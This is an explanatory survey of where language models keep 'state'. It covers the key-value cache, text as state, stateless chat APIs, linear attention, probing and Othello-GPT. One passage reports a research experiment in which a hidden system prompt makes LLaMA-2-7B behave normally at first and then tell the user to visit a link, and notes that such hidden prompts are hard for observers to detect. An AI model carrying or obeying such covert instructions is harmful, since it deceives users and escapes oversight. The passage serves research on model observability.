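# What counts as state in language models, and which kinds of state models can be said to use

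## What a state is and where a language model could keep one

In computer science, the state of a process is the information it keeps from its past that, together with the next input, determines what it does next. A television that moves up one channel at the press of a button has to store the current channel number, but not how the viewer got there. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text one small piece at a time, and researchers disagree about what counts as their state. Some point to the numbers inside the network, others to the text the model has written so far, and others to the data in an outside program that the model operates, such as a Python interpreter. This matters in practice because anyone who wants to check or correct a long computation halfway through has to know where the intermediate result is stored.

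### States and transitions

The concept comes from automata theory, the study of simple abstract machines. A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states, including a starting state and some accepting states, a finite alphabet of input symbols, and a transition rule δ that takes the current state and the next symbol and returns the next state:

qₜ₊₁ = δ(qₜ, xₜ₊₁)

The machine accepts a string if reading it leaves the machine in an accepting state. The state is its only memory, so qₜ has to contain any information about earlier symbols that could matter later.

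Three variables make a small automaton of this kind. Let a=1, b=2 and c=3, and let each input swap the contents of two of them. There are six states, one for each arrangement of the three numbers. Swapping a and b gives a=2, b=1, c=3, and then swapping b and c gives a=2, b=3, c=1. Starting again from a=1, b=2, c=3, swapping b and c and then a and c gives the same arrangement. Someone who sees only the current arrangement can predict the effect of any further swaps as well as someone who watched from the start. Storing the arrangement also takes much less information than storing the swaps. There are 59,049 different sequences of ten swaps, but they all end in one of three arrangements, because an even number of swaps can reach only half of the six.

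In 1957 John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved a theorem that makes this kind of forgetting precise. Two histories belong to the same class if every continuation is either accepted after both or rejected after both. These classes are the states of the smallest automaton that accepts the same sequences. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to models that generate sequences. It says a model recovers an automaton if, after every valid history, the model can generate exactly the sequences the automaton allows.

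They also show why checking only one step ahead is a poor test. In their simplified Connect-4, two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and the state is the number of disks in each column. A model that picks a column at random has no information about the board, but when each column can hold 1,000 disks, its move is legal in more than 99% of states. This happens because very different boards can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns.

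### World state and computational state

When applied to language models, the word "state" can mean two things. The world state is the situation that a text describes. After the first swap, for example, the variables hold a=2, b=1, c=3, whether or not anyone has worked this out. The computational state is what the process handling the text carries from one step to the next.

A process can have enough information to continue without having worked out the current situation. It might keep the three current values and update them at every swap, or it might keep a copy of the instructions and go through them only when somebody asks for c. Both are enough to continue from. A complete record of the past always satisfies the definition of a state, though it grows with every line. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it "has the state", if one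 requires only enough information to continue and the other requires the current situation to be already worked out.

Researchers use the word both ways. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) use it to mean the world state. They train models on sequences of permutations, which are rearrangements of a fixed set of objects, and call each permutation an action and the combined result so far the state. The swaps above are a three-object case. With five or more objects, a whole family of other problems can be translated into this one, including simulating finite automata and evaluating Boolean expressions. In *M²RNN*, Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) define state tracking as determining the state of a system from a sequence of updates to it.

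In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) use "state" to mean computational state, the information a process needs to continue. Different computations can lead to the same state, so it need not show how the process got there and can leave out most of the work. A slip of paper with "a=2, b=3, c=1" on it is a state in this sense, because it is enough to continue from, though nobody could tell from it which swaps came before.

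### How a transformer produces text

Most current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that is still a standard example, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers. The numbers the network computes as it processes the text are called activations. They change with the input, while the weights, which are the numbers learned in training, stay fixed.

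A layer performs two operations and adds the output of each to a running vector at every position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, call that running vector the residual stream and describe it as a shared channel between the components. One of the operations, the multilayer perceptron, transforms each position by itself. The other, attention, moves information between positions. Every position computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. Position t then receives a weighted average of the values at positions s up to and including its own, and the weight of position s is proportional to

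exp(qₜ · kₛ / √d)

where qₜ is the query at t, kₛ the key at s, and d the length of these vectors. Positions whose keys match the query best contribute most.

No position can draw on later ones, so adding text at the end leaves the activations at all earlier positions unchanged. Information in a single pass therefore moves only forward through the text, and it moves only upward through the layers. The number of layers thus limits how many steps a pass can carry out if each step needs the result of the one before.

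To generate text, the network turns the top-layer vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program draws one token, appends it, and runs the network on the longer text. Levy and colleagues write this loop as

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where S₀ is the user's input, M is one run of the network and ⊕ means appending. They treat the random draw as part of the call, so that M counts as an ordinary function. The input has a maximum length, which Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, puts at about 100,000 tokens in a typical case. Tokens older than that no longer influence the next one.

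Running the whole text through the network again for each new token would waste computation, because the activations for earlier tokens come out the same every time. Programs therefore save the keys and values of past tokens in a key-value cache. *InfoFlow KV* (Teng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a prefill phase, which computes these vectors for the whole prompt in one pass, from a decoding phase, which adds a key and value for each generated token. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) explains that the vectors come from the context and are separate from the learned weights. The space they need grows in proportion to the length of the context.

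The cache fits the definition of a state well. In *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics…*, a control-theory account of language models, Pakniyat (2026) proves that the cache is an exact internal state of the generating process. The proof relies on the fact that later tokens do not change earlier activations. The cache is also dispensable. The experiments in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) removed it, recomputed everything from scratch, and got identical tokens from all the models tested when the program always chose the most probable token. It is disputed whether a store that a program can discard and rebuild from the text is a state in its own right.

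Some other architectures keep a recurrent state, a memory of fixed size that every token overwrites. Mishra and colleagues give a general form for many of them:

Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁A(xₜ) + B(xₜ)

Here Hₜ is a matrix, xₜ is the current input, and A and B are matrices that depend on that input. The equation has the same form as an automaton's transition rule. A fixed-size memory can lose older details as the text gets longer, whereas a key-value cache keeps an entry for every past token.

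Current language models often write a chain of thought, which is text that comes before the answer and works towards it. The network generates this text in the same way as any other, and each token becomes part of the input to the next run. Models also call tools. In Pakniyat's description, the model emits a token that marks a call, generation pauses, an outside program runs, and its output is added to the text before generation resumes. Anything else the program holds, such as an interpreter's variables or the open goals in a proof assistant, stays outside the text unless the program returns it.

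### One computation in three places

The answer to the prompt "a=1, b=2, c=3. Swap a and b. Swap b and c. What is c?" is 1. After the first swap, the values are a=2, b=1, c=3. The prompt doesn't contain this arrangement, so a system that works it out must store it somewhere.

The state could be in the activations. Suppose for simplicity that each of the three statements is one token. In what Li and colleagues call the sequential algorithm, the starting values are at the first position. The first layer combines them with "swap a and b" and puts a vector for a=2, b=1, c=3 at the second position. The second layer combines that vector with "swap b and c" and puts a vector for a=2, b=3, c=1 at the third. Each further swap needs another layer.

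The network could also reach the answer without forming the intermediate arrangement. It could merge the two swaps into a single rule, by which a takes b's value, b takes c's and c takes a's, and apply that rule to the starting numbers. Or it could start from the question and trace c's value back to b, and from there to a, which started at 1. All of these routes give the right answer, so an observer cannot tell from the answer alone which one the network took.

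The model could instead keep the intermediate values in written text. Before it answers, it might write "After the first swap, a=2, b=1, c=3". Those tokens are then part of the input to every later run of the network, which only has to apply the second swap to them. The written line would remain even if the program deleted every activation and started again from the text.

Suppose a model using a Python interpreter sends `a, b, c = 1, 2, 3`, then `a, b = b, a`, then `b, c = c, b`. After the second command, the interpreter's memory holds a=2, b=1, c=3, and the third command overwrites b and c. The text contains the commands but no intermediate values. If the model then sends `print(c)`, the interpreter returns 1, which is added to the text. Here anyone could rebuild the variables by running the commands again. But rerunning them might give different values if a had come from a random number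 generator, or from a file that had since changed.

Suppose an experimenter changes b from 1 to 9 after the first swap. The second swap should then give a=2, b=3, c=9. The interpreter will print 9 because it uses only the stored values. If the experimenter edits the written line, the model may answer 9, or it may use the original prompt instead and answer 1. Activations are the hardest case because the experimenter must first find which of many thousands of numbers represent b=1, if any do.

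### Four grades of claim

Claims about state in language models come in four grades. Information about the state is present in a store if some procedure could in principle recover it from the store's contents. It is decodable if a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, recovers it from examples the probe wasn't trained on. It is used if changing it changes the model's later behaviour in the way its content predicts. The state is updated step by step if the process computes each new state from the previous one and the latest event, without going back over the whole history.

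To say that a model's activations contain some information is a very weak claim. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that the complete input to a deterministic model constrains the activations that follow, so the activations cannot hold information that the input lacks. The three-variable prompt, for example, already contains the final arrangement in the sense that anyone can work it out from the instructions. The questions worth investigating are how the network organises this information and whether it uses it.

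Decodability asks for more. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method, whose simplest form is a linear probe:

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

In this formula, h is a vector of activations, ŷ is the predicted property, W and b are numbers the researcher fits to labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction. To look for the value of c, a researcher would run a model on many swap problems, record the activations at the last token of each, fit the probe on some of the problems and test it on the rest. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed by detecting something that is only correlated with the property, and that later layers may never use what it finds. A more complex probe may even do the computation itself. If the activations record only the starting values and the two swaps, a powerful enough probe could learn to carry out the swaps, and its success would not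 be evidence that the model had done so.

A model can also answer a question wrongly when a probe can find the right answer. The prompts in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) assign a task to each of several named entities, add distracting tokens, and then ask for one entity's task. When gpt-oss-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, answered wrongly, a probe picked the right task 73% of the time.

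Showing that a model uses a state requires an intervention, in which the experimenter changes an activation, a token or a tool's data and observes what the model does next. The usual method for activations is patching. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, copies selected activations from the first run into the second, and checks whether the answer moves towards the first input's answer. A probe can decode information that the model isn't using and can fail to decode information that it is using. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both cases in image models that count objects. Probes read the count accurately from some final-layer tokens, but patching those tokens no longer affected the prediction. Patching tokens in the middle layers flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count from them.

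Showing that a model updates a state step by step requires different evidence. A model could compute the final arrangement in a single merged operation and then use it to answer. Intervening on that arrangement would change the answer as expected, even though the activations never represented the intermediate arrangement a=2, b=1, c=3.

### Three views and four disagreements

Levy and colleagues argue that the text is the only state, because each run of the network needs nothing else from earlier runs. A rival view is that the state is in the activations, where the network may have already computed the world state in a form that does not appear in the text. On a third view, the model and its tools form one system, whose state includes an interpreter's variables as much as anything in the network.

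These views differ on whether anything not in the text passes from one step to the next, when information found in the activations counts as used, whether models update a state at each event or work it out when asked, and whether written reasoning works as state.

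## The view that the text is the only state

Levy and colleagues explain this view with a whiteboard analogy. Someone is in a room with a problem written on the board, and every ten seconds their memory resets to what it was when they came in. In each interval they can read the board and add one word. To solve the problem, they have to write down intermediate results. They might do several calculations in their head and write only the last result, and they might use abbreviations that mean nothing to anyone else. An observer could read every word on the board and still misunderstand how they solved the problem.

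The person stands for the model, each interval for one run of the network, and the words for tokens. One run can do only a limited amount of work, so a long calculation has to extend over many runs, connected only by the tokens. In the recursion Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ), the network M receives only the text so far, Sₖ. Levy and colleagues argue that the key-value cache is no exception, because the numbers it holds from earlier runs are ones the network would otherwise recompute from the tokens. They also think the popular comparison with a scratchpad is misleading, because a person with a scratchpad still has their own memory, while a model has only the text.

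This view arose from a puzzle about chain of thought. Writing out reasoning makes models' answers more accurate, yet the reasoning often leaves out things that affected the answer. These findings are compatible if the text is a state, because a state only has to let the process continue.

"Text" here has to mean the sequence of tokens, not the characters on a screen. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, distinguishes the two and points out that later runs of the network use only the tokens. The same characters can come from different tokens. If a vocabulary contains "swap", "sw" and "ap", the word "swap" can be one token or two, and the network receives a different input in each case. Someone who saves the displayed conversation and converts it back into tokens may therefore not recover the original state.

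### The Catalan numbers

Levy and colleagues illustrate what follows from calling the text a state with a process much simpler than a language model. The Catalan numbers are a sequence that appears in many counting problems. It starts with C₀ = 1, and each later number comes from all the earlier ones:

Cₙ = C₀Cₙ₋₁ + C₁Cₙ₋₂ + … + Cₙ₋₁C₀

The first six are 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and 42. Suppose a function receives a request for the sixth number, together with the numbers found so far, and returns the next one. A program appends each result to the list and calls the function again. On the last call the function receives 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and computes

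1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42

The list is a state in the full sense. The function has no other memory, and if someone changed the 14 to 15 before the last call, the result would be 44.

However, the list doesn't record the computation. It leaves out the products and sums, and a different method would have produced the same list. Each Catalan number is also the previous one multiplied by (4n−2)/(n+1), which gives 14 × 18/6 = 42. A reader of the list can't tell which formula the function used, but an experimenter could find out by changing the 5 to 6 before the last call. The first formula would then give 44, and the second would still give 42. The list doesn't even have to contain every intermediate result. Levy and colleagues imagine a function that computes two numbers in each call but writes down only the second, so its list would be 1, 5, 42. It recomputes the missing numbers whenever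 it needs them.

In another variant, the function adds 10 to every number it writes, so the list becomes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. At each call, the function subtracts 10 from each entry before computing the next Catalan number. At the end it subtracts 10 from 52 and reports 42. The process still works, though a reader who took the entries for Catalan numbers would think every one was wrong. If that reader corrected 24 to 14, the function would subtract 10 from 14, use 4 in the next calculation, and report 22.

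A process, then, need not use a state according to the meaning a reader finds in it. Levy and colleagues suggest that in a chain of thought, a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might encode something unrelated to reconsidering. The example shows that this is possible, not that language models do it. Levy and colleagues also note that models learn from a great deal of human writing, in which earlier sentences usually support later ones through their ordinary meaning, and that an encoding unrelated to that meaning might take extra computation for no benefit. They leave the question open, and only experiments on chains of thought can settle it.

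### What the tokens determine

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) puts the idea that the text is enough into mathematical form. It proves that any model that generates text token by token from a window of limited length is equivalent to a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. The states are the possible token sequences, so a model with two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. From the state 10, the chain can move to 100 or 101. The state 101 fills the window, so the oldest token drops out when a new one is added, and the next state is 010 or 011. Zekri and colleagues trained a small network with this vocabulary and window and wrote down its complete behaviour as a 14-by-14 table of probabilities.

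That table doesn't include the activations. But the proof doesn't depend on what happens inside the network, so it would hold whether the network tracked the world state perfectly or not at all.

In *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2025) ask whether a language model is observable in the control theory sense, meaning that someone who sees only its inputs and outputs can work out its internal state. They describe the model with three quantities. The window x(t) holds the last c tokens, y(t) = φ(x(t)) is the result of running the network φ on them, and u(t) = π(y(t)) is the token that the selection rule π picks. At the next step the window loses its oldest token and gains u(t). They call x(t) the "state", though they describe it as just a copy of the data and think the activations have a better claim to the name "mental state".

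An observer can learn little about the activations from a single token, because infinitely many values of y(t) lead to the same choice. Much more can be learned from a sequence of tokens, because each chosen token goes back into the window, so after t steps the last t entries of the window are the last t outputs. After c steps the observer has seen the whole window and can compute the activations by applying φ to it. An observer who also knows the original prompt can do this from the start. The proof in the paper's first version, *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024), is only a few lines long, because almost everything in it follows from the fact that outputs become inputs.

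The theorem assumes that φ and π are deterministic, but random selection makes little difference because the observer sees which token the program drew. The more important conditions are that the observer sees all the tokens and can run φ, which requires the model's weights. Users of commercial models don't have the weights. Even someone who did would get a very long list of numbers and would still have to find out what they represent, so a state that is observable in this sense may still be hard to understand.

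The result also fails when some of the text is hidden. Companies often begin a conversation with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that users don't see. Liu and colleagues tried 100 different one-token system prompts on GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B and compared up to 100 tokens of output. As many as 35% of the system prompts led to identical output from GPT-2, and as many as 20% from LLaMA-2-7B. They then searched for a user prompt that would make the hidden token easier to identify. In a test on GPT-2 with 1,000 candidates, the best one they found reduced the largest group of indistinguishable system prompts to about 1% of the total, which still left several that no observer could tell apart.

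One hidden prompt was designed to take effect partway through the response. When asked whether large language models are dangerous, LLaMA-2-7B began with the same sentence under this system prompt as under a harmless one. It then continued the explanation under the harmless prompt, but told the user to visit a link under the hidden one. Because the same visible text was followed by different continuations, the visible text was not the state.

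A hidden prompt made of tokens is no objection to Levy and colleagues, whose Sₖ includes everything the network receives, whether or not the user can see it. But the prompt in the link experiment was a vector that didn't have to match any token in the vocabulary, so the network received something that wasn't text. Liu and colleagues also prove that observability fails completely in some models that feed a vector computed from y(t) back into themselves in place of a chosen token. Researchers have built experimental models that pass vectors forward in this way, so the text-only view applies to a particular design and not to language models in general.

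### Stateless chat services

Programmers have a version of this view too. They call a service stateless if it can answer each request from the contents of that request alone. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Using the Messages API*, calls the interface between Claude and other programs stateless, because the developer's program sends the whole conversation every time. It also states that the earlier replies in the conversation need not have come from Claude. A developer can make one up, and the service has no record of its own to check it against.

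Because the program resends the whole conversation every turn, the total number of tokens sent grows faster than the conversation itself. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens, a ten-turn conversation is 10,000 tokens long, but the program sends 55,000 tokens in total: 1,000 on the first turn, 2,000 on the second, and so on.

In November 2025 two software developers disagreed publicly about whether "stateless" is the right word. Ronacher (2025), in *LLM APIs are a Synchronization Problem*, argued that the developer and the provider hold different copies of a conversation. The provider adds tokens the developer never sees, such as role markers, tool definitions and search results. Some providers also hide their models' reasoning and return an encrypted block that the developer must send back with the next request. OpenAI's Responses API can keep the history on the server, but Ronacher had seen it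 get stuck in ways he couldn't recover from. He thought designers of these services should learn from software that keeps copies of a document consistent across many computers. He also claimed that sending the tokens again recovers the text of a conversation but not "the exact derived state the model had built".

Zechner (2025) answered the same day in *Armin is wrong and here's why*. He wrote that the developer's program doesn't have to synchronise anything. It sends the encrypted block back unread, much as a web browser returns a cookie, and from its side the server is "still essentially stateless". He regarded the cache only as a way to save time. But he conceded that if the provider deletes the data behind an encrypted block, the developer can't reconstruct the hidden reasoning. Some providers also give the model a virtual machine where it can store files as it works. He thought losing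 those files could be catastrophic for the task, whereas the task can usually continue without the hidden reasoning.

Ronacher's claim about the derived state is mathematically mistaken, since the same weights and the same complete sequence of tokens give the same activations. It is partly true on real computers, because they round numbers. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) ran three models with and without a cache and found that the outputs differed in 16-bit arithmetic but agreed in 32-bit arithmetic. The two methods add the same quantities in a different order, so their rounding errors differ. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* reports identical tokens with and without the cache, so the effect presumably depends on the setup.

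The rest of the disagreement is about who has the tokens. Most of what Ronacher lists as hidden is text that the network receives but the developer has no copy of. The files on a virtual machine are an exception, because they can affect what happens next without ever having been in the text.

Recent products make it even harder to tell whether text is the only state. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, sends the full history with each request to keep the requests "fully stateless". This also suits customers who don't allow OpenAI to store their data. The reasoning is sent back and forth encrypted, and OpenAI keeps the key. When a conversation gets too long, the service replaces it with a shorter list of items. Bolin says one of these is an encrypted item that "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation".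 He doesn't specify whether it contains a summary in tokens or something else, such as vectors. If it contains tokens, the network is still working from text alone.

Anthropic is testing a feature that lets the server keep the conversation, so that each request contains only the new messages. The server drops the conversation if no request arrives for five minutes. The feature changes where the transcript is stored, but the network can still receive exactly the same tokens. We therefore learn little about the model from whether a service is stateless. Even a server that keeps nothing between requests can keep a cache while it generates a thousand-token reply.

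### Does "recomputable" mean "not a state"?

Going from "the text is enough" to "the text is the only state" requires assuming that a store doesn't count as state if a program can rebuild it from something else. Ordinary usage doesn't support this. An interpreter's variables are clearly state, even when, as in the swap example, anyone could rebuild them by running the commands again. A bank can recompute a balance from the list of transactions, but the balance is still part of the account's state. Ronacher and Zechner disagree about a lot, but both describe the cache as derived state, meaning that a program can reconstruct it from a more basic record.

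The same assumption would also imply that the text is not state, because the activations determine the text as well. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that if a standard transformer starts with random weights and is trained for a finite number of ordinary steps, the probability that two different prompts produce the same vector at the last position is zero. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no pair that produced the same vector.

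Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from activations. Their method tries out tokens at the first position until the network produces the recorded vector, keeps that token, and repeats the process at each later position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 small's activations in 28 seconds on average. They describe such activations as "the prompt in disguise". Since the text can be recovered from activations, a rule that a store isn't state if something else determines it would exclude the text as well as the cache.

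The text survives a restart, and a person can move it to another computer or edit it. If someone edits the text and runs the network again, all the later activations change to match, whereas an edit to the cache disappears as soon as the program recomputes it. These are good reasons to treat the text as the more basic record, but they don't rule out a role for the cache. A program can produce the next token from the cache and the newest token alone, without going back to the rest of the text.

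A transformer that processes its text again repeats the same calculations at every earlier position, including those whose results never appeared in the text, and later positions can use those results through attention. The whiteboard analogy is misleading on this point because the person in the room loses every calculation they didn't write down. Levy and colleagues do state that each run recreates the earlier internal states exactly, but this means that a network could work out a=2, b=1, c=3 while processing "swap a and b", never write it down, and still have it available many tokens later.

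The recomputability argument shows only that the complete text is sufficient, which is a modest conclusion because a full record of the past is always a state. Two different lists of swaps can lead to the same arrangement, but they are different states in the Markov chain of Zekri and colleagues because their tokens differ. The text is a state whether or not the network has worked out the arrangement.

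### Random choices and deleted text

When a program picks tokens at random, the text determines the probabilities for the next token but not the token itself. A state in a random process only has to determine the probabilities of what comes next, so the text still qualifies, and it includes each token once the program has drawn it. If the program supplies each call with a new random seed, the number that starts a random number generator, the seed is just another input, as Levy and colleagues assume. But many programs start a generator once and let it run, and then the generator has a state of its own. Repeating the exact continuation from the middle of a reply requires that state as well as the text.

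Deleted text is a more serious complication. Suppose a long conversation begins with "a=1, b=2, c=3" and outgrows the window, so the program deletes this line. If the program then runs the network afresh on the remaining text, the starting values are lost unless they appear again later. Zekri and colleagues and Liu and colleagues assume this case in their proofs, where only the tokens in the window count. But a program could also delete the line and keep the cached keys and values for the tokens after it. The network computed those vectors while the line was still there, so they may contain information about a, b and c. Two conversations with identical remaining text could then continue differently, and no one could rebuild the cache from that text alone.

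## The view that the activations hold the state

The view that a model's state is in its activations combines two claims. The claim about computation is that the numbers a transformer keeps from earlier tokens are enough for it to continue, so they count as its state. The claim about content is that those numbers encode the situation the text describes, such as the current values of a, b and c. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a transformer with random weights has learned nothing about variables or swaps, but its key-value cache works the same way as a trained model's. A proof about the architecture can therefore establish the claim about computation, but testing the claim about content requires experiments on trained models.

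### The cache as a state

Pakniyat makes the claim about computation exact. Let Xₙ be the cache after n tokens, which contains every key and value from every layer. When a new token w arrives, one function gives the next cache and another gives the scores for the token that will follow w:

Xₙ₊₁ = f(Xₙ, w)

z = g(Xₙ, w)

The equation for the cache has the same form as an automaton's transition rule. To apply it, the network computes w's keys and values, and the program adds them to the cache without changing the old entries.

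The cache grows quickly. In GPT-2 small, each token adds 18,432 numbers, because each of the 12 layers stores a key and a value of 768 numbers each. A full window of 1,024 tokens takes almost 19 million numbers.

Pakniyat calls the cache a "minimal sufficient statistic" of the past. The proof shows that it is sufficient, but it isn't minimal in the sense of Myhill and Nerode, whose smallest automaton merges all histories that allow the same continuations. For example, two different lists of swaps that both end in a=2, b=3, c=1 leave two different caches, each with an entry for every token. The cache is closer to a complete record than to a summary. Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues (2025), who also treat it as the model's memory state in *Bottlenecked Transformers*, point out that it contains all the earlier caches.

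They think this hinders reasoning, because the cache keeps details that no longer matter. They add a second network that rewrites some of the cached entries each time the model finishes a line. This improved scores on some mathematics tests by up to 6.6 percentage points. Running the original network on the text then no longer reproduces the cache, because the second network has changed it.

### A state of fixed size

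Ordinary attention has to keep every key because the weight of a past token, exp(q · k / √d), depends on the query and the key together, and the query comes later. Linear attention replaces this weight with φ(q) · φ(k), where a function φ acts on the query and the key separately. The network can then add up the contributions of past tokens before the query arrives. Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, describe the result as two running totals:

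Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ + φ(kᵢ) ⊗ vᵢ

Zᵢ = Zᵢ₋₁ + φ(kᵢ)

Here ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a matrix. Both totals start at zero. The output at position i is

yᵢ = φ(qᵢ)ᵀSᵢ / φ(qᵢ)ᵀZᵢ

The output is still a weighted average of past values. Suppose each vector is a single number and φ leaves it unchanged. Two tokens with keys 1 and 2 and values 10 and 40 give S = 1×10 + 2×40 = 90 and Z = 1 + 2 = 3, so the output is 90/3 = 30. Two tokens that both have key 1.5 and value 30 give the same S and Z, so the layer treats the two histories identically from then on.

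A recurrent state can thus merge different histories, as an automaton's state does. An automaton merges only histories whose differences no longer matter, but these equations don't guarantee that for linear attention. It merges any histories that produce the same totals, so training has to produce keys and values that make the totals differ when the differences between histories matter.

Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, side by side. If a head uses vectors of length d, its totals take d² + d numbers. Heads in GPT-2 small use vectors of length 64, so a linear-attention head of that size would store 4,160 numbers however long the text became. An ordinary head of the same size stores 128 numbers per token, which exceeds 4,160 from the 33rd token on. Mishra and colleagues give the general form Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁A(xₜ) + B(xₜ). In this version of linear attention, A leaves the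 previous state unchanged, so the state only accumulates. Other choices of A let a model discard old information.

Some recent models, such as Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, combine ordinary and linear layers. Their state consists of a growing cache for the ordinary layers and fixed-size totals, a recurrent state, for the linear ones. A program can recompute both from the text, so anyone who thinks that recomputability disqualifies the cache should also reject the recurrent state, even though a recurrent state is the closest thing in a language model to the state of an automaton.

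### Text about changing situations

The claim about content had its first thorough test before chatbots became popular. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) investigated whether activations encode the unstated consequences of events in a text. For example, if a chest contains only a key and the text continues, "You pick up the key," the chest is now empty.

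They used BART and T5, two transformers that have an encoder for the input and a decoder for the output. Unlike the transformers described so far, the encoder lets every position draw on later text as well as earlier text. Their Alchemy texts begin with the contents of several beakers ("the first beaker has 2 green") and continue with human-written instructions to pour, drain or mix them. Their TextWorld texts are records of computer-generated text adventures with rooms, doors and containers. They trained the models to continue these texts, froze the weights, and trained a linear probe to predict the current situation. In Alchemy, the probe received the average activation over the words that introduced a beaker and was trained to predict what that beaker held after all the instructions.

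The table gives the percentage of cases in which T5's activations and three simpler methods gave the right answer. An entity counts as right only if every fact about it is right, and a situation only if every entity in it is right.

| Method | Alchemy, beakers | Alchemy, whole situations | TextWorld, entities | TextWorld, whole situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on trained T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
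| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Guessing the most frequent final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The trained model is clearly better than the alternatives, but on single beakers it beats an untrained network by only about 11 percentage points. Most of what the probe detected came from general training on ordinary text. When Li, Nye and Andreas left out the extra training on Alchemy, the probe on T5 still got 74.1% of beakers right.

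In Alchemy, the information about each beaker was mostly in the activations at its own description, especially at the colour word. Probes on the descriptions of other beakers did hardly better than guessing the most frequent state. The information was less localised in TextWorld, where probing for facts about one object at the mentions of a different one lowered accuracy for single entities by only one to three percentage points.

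Where the state is located in Alchemy depends on the encoder's design. The words "the first beaker has 2 green" come before the instruction that drains the beaker, but the encoder lets that instruction affect their activations. The models behind current assistants can't do this, because their activations at earlier positions don't change when later tokens are added. They would have to represent the beaker's new contents at a later token.

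To test whether the models used the information, Li, Nye and Andreas wrote pairs of texts that started with the same amounts but ended by emptying different beakers. They ran the encoder on both texts and copied the activations for the second text's empty beaker into the run on the first. No text had produced this combination of activations, but if the activations encoded the beakers' contents, the decoder should continue as if both beakers were empty and not describe pouring from either. With T5, 75.4% of the continuations were consistent with both beakers being empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unedited runs. With BART, the figure was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%.

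*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) objects that a model does not necessarily use the information a probe can extract from it. The copying experiment partly answers this objection, because editing the activations changed the output. But it tested only whether a beaker was empty, and the copied activations might have recorded only that an instruction drained the beaker. The thesis also reports that adding explicit descriptions of the state to the training text improved both state prediction and language modelling on Alchemy. Models that already extracted the whole state from the instructions would have gained little from these descriptions.

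### Othello-GPT

Board games allow a cleaner test, because the rules determine the state exactly. In Othello, two players take turns on an eight-by-eight board that has four discs in the centre at the start. A player who places a disc flips all the opposing discs in a straight line between it and another of the player's discs, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one disc. One move can therefore change the colour of discs that have been on the board since the beginning.

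Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello games, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The version that most later studies use has 8 layers, vectors of 512 numbers, and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. Each move in its training games was a random choice among the legal ones, so it learned which moves are legal but nothing about strategy. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested it on 1,000 new games and found that the move it ranked highest was legal in 99.94% of positions.

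Memorised games can't explain this. The researchers also trained a model only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) report in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that it did equally well on games that began with the fourth.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues looked for the board by training a probe for each square to predict whether it was black, white or empty. Linear probes were right about 76% to 79% of the time. Nonlinear probes, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, reached 88% to 98%, and Goldstein and Levinstein report a lowest error rate of 1.7%. But a nonlinear probe might have extracted the list of moves from the activations and computed the board itself.

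The researchers therefore edited the activations, as the online summary *Large language models learn to represent the world* describes. They chose a position and adjusted the activations little by little until the probes gave a slightly different board. When the network continued from the edited activations, it predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, this worked even for boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. A network that only matched the current list of moves against lists it had learned would have nothing to match for such a board.

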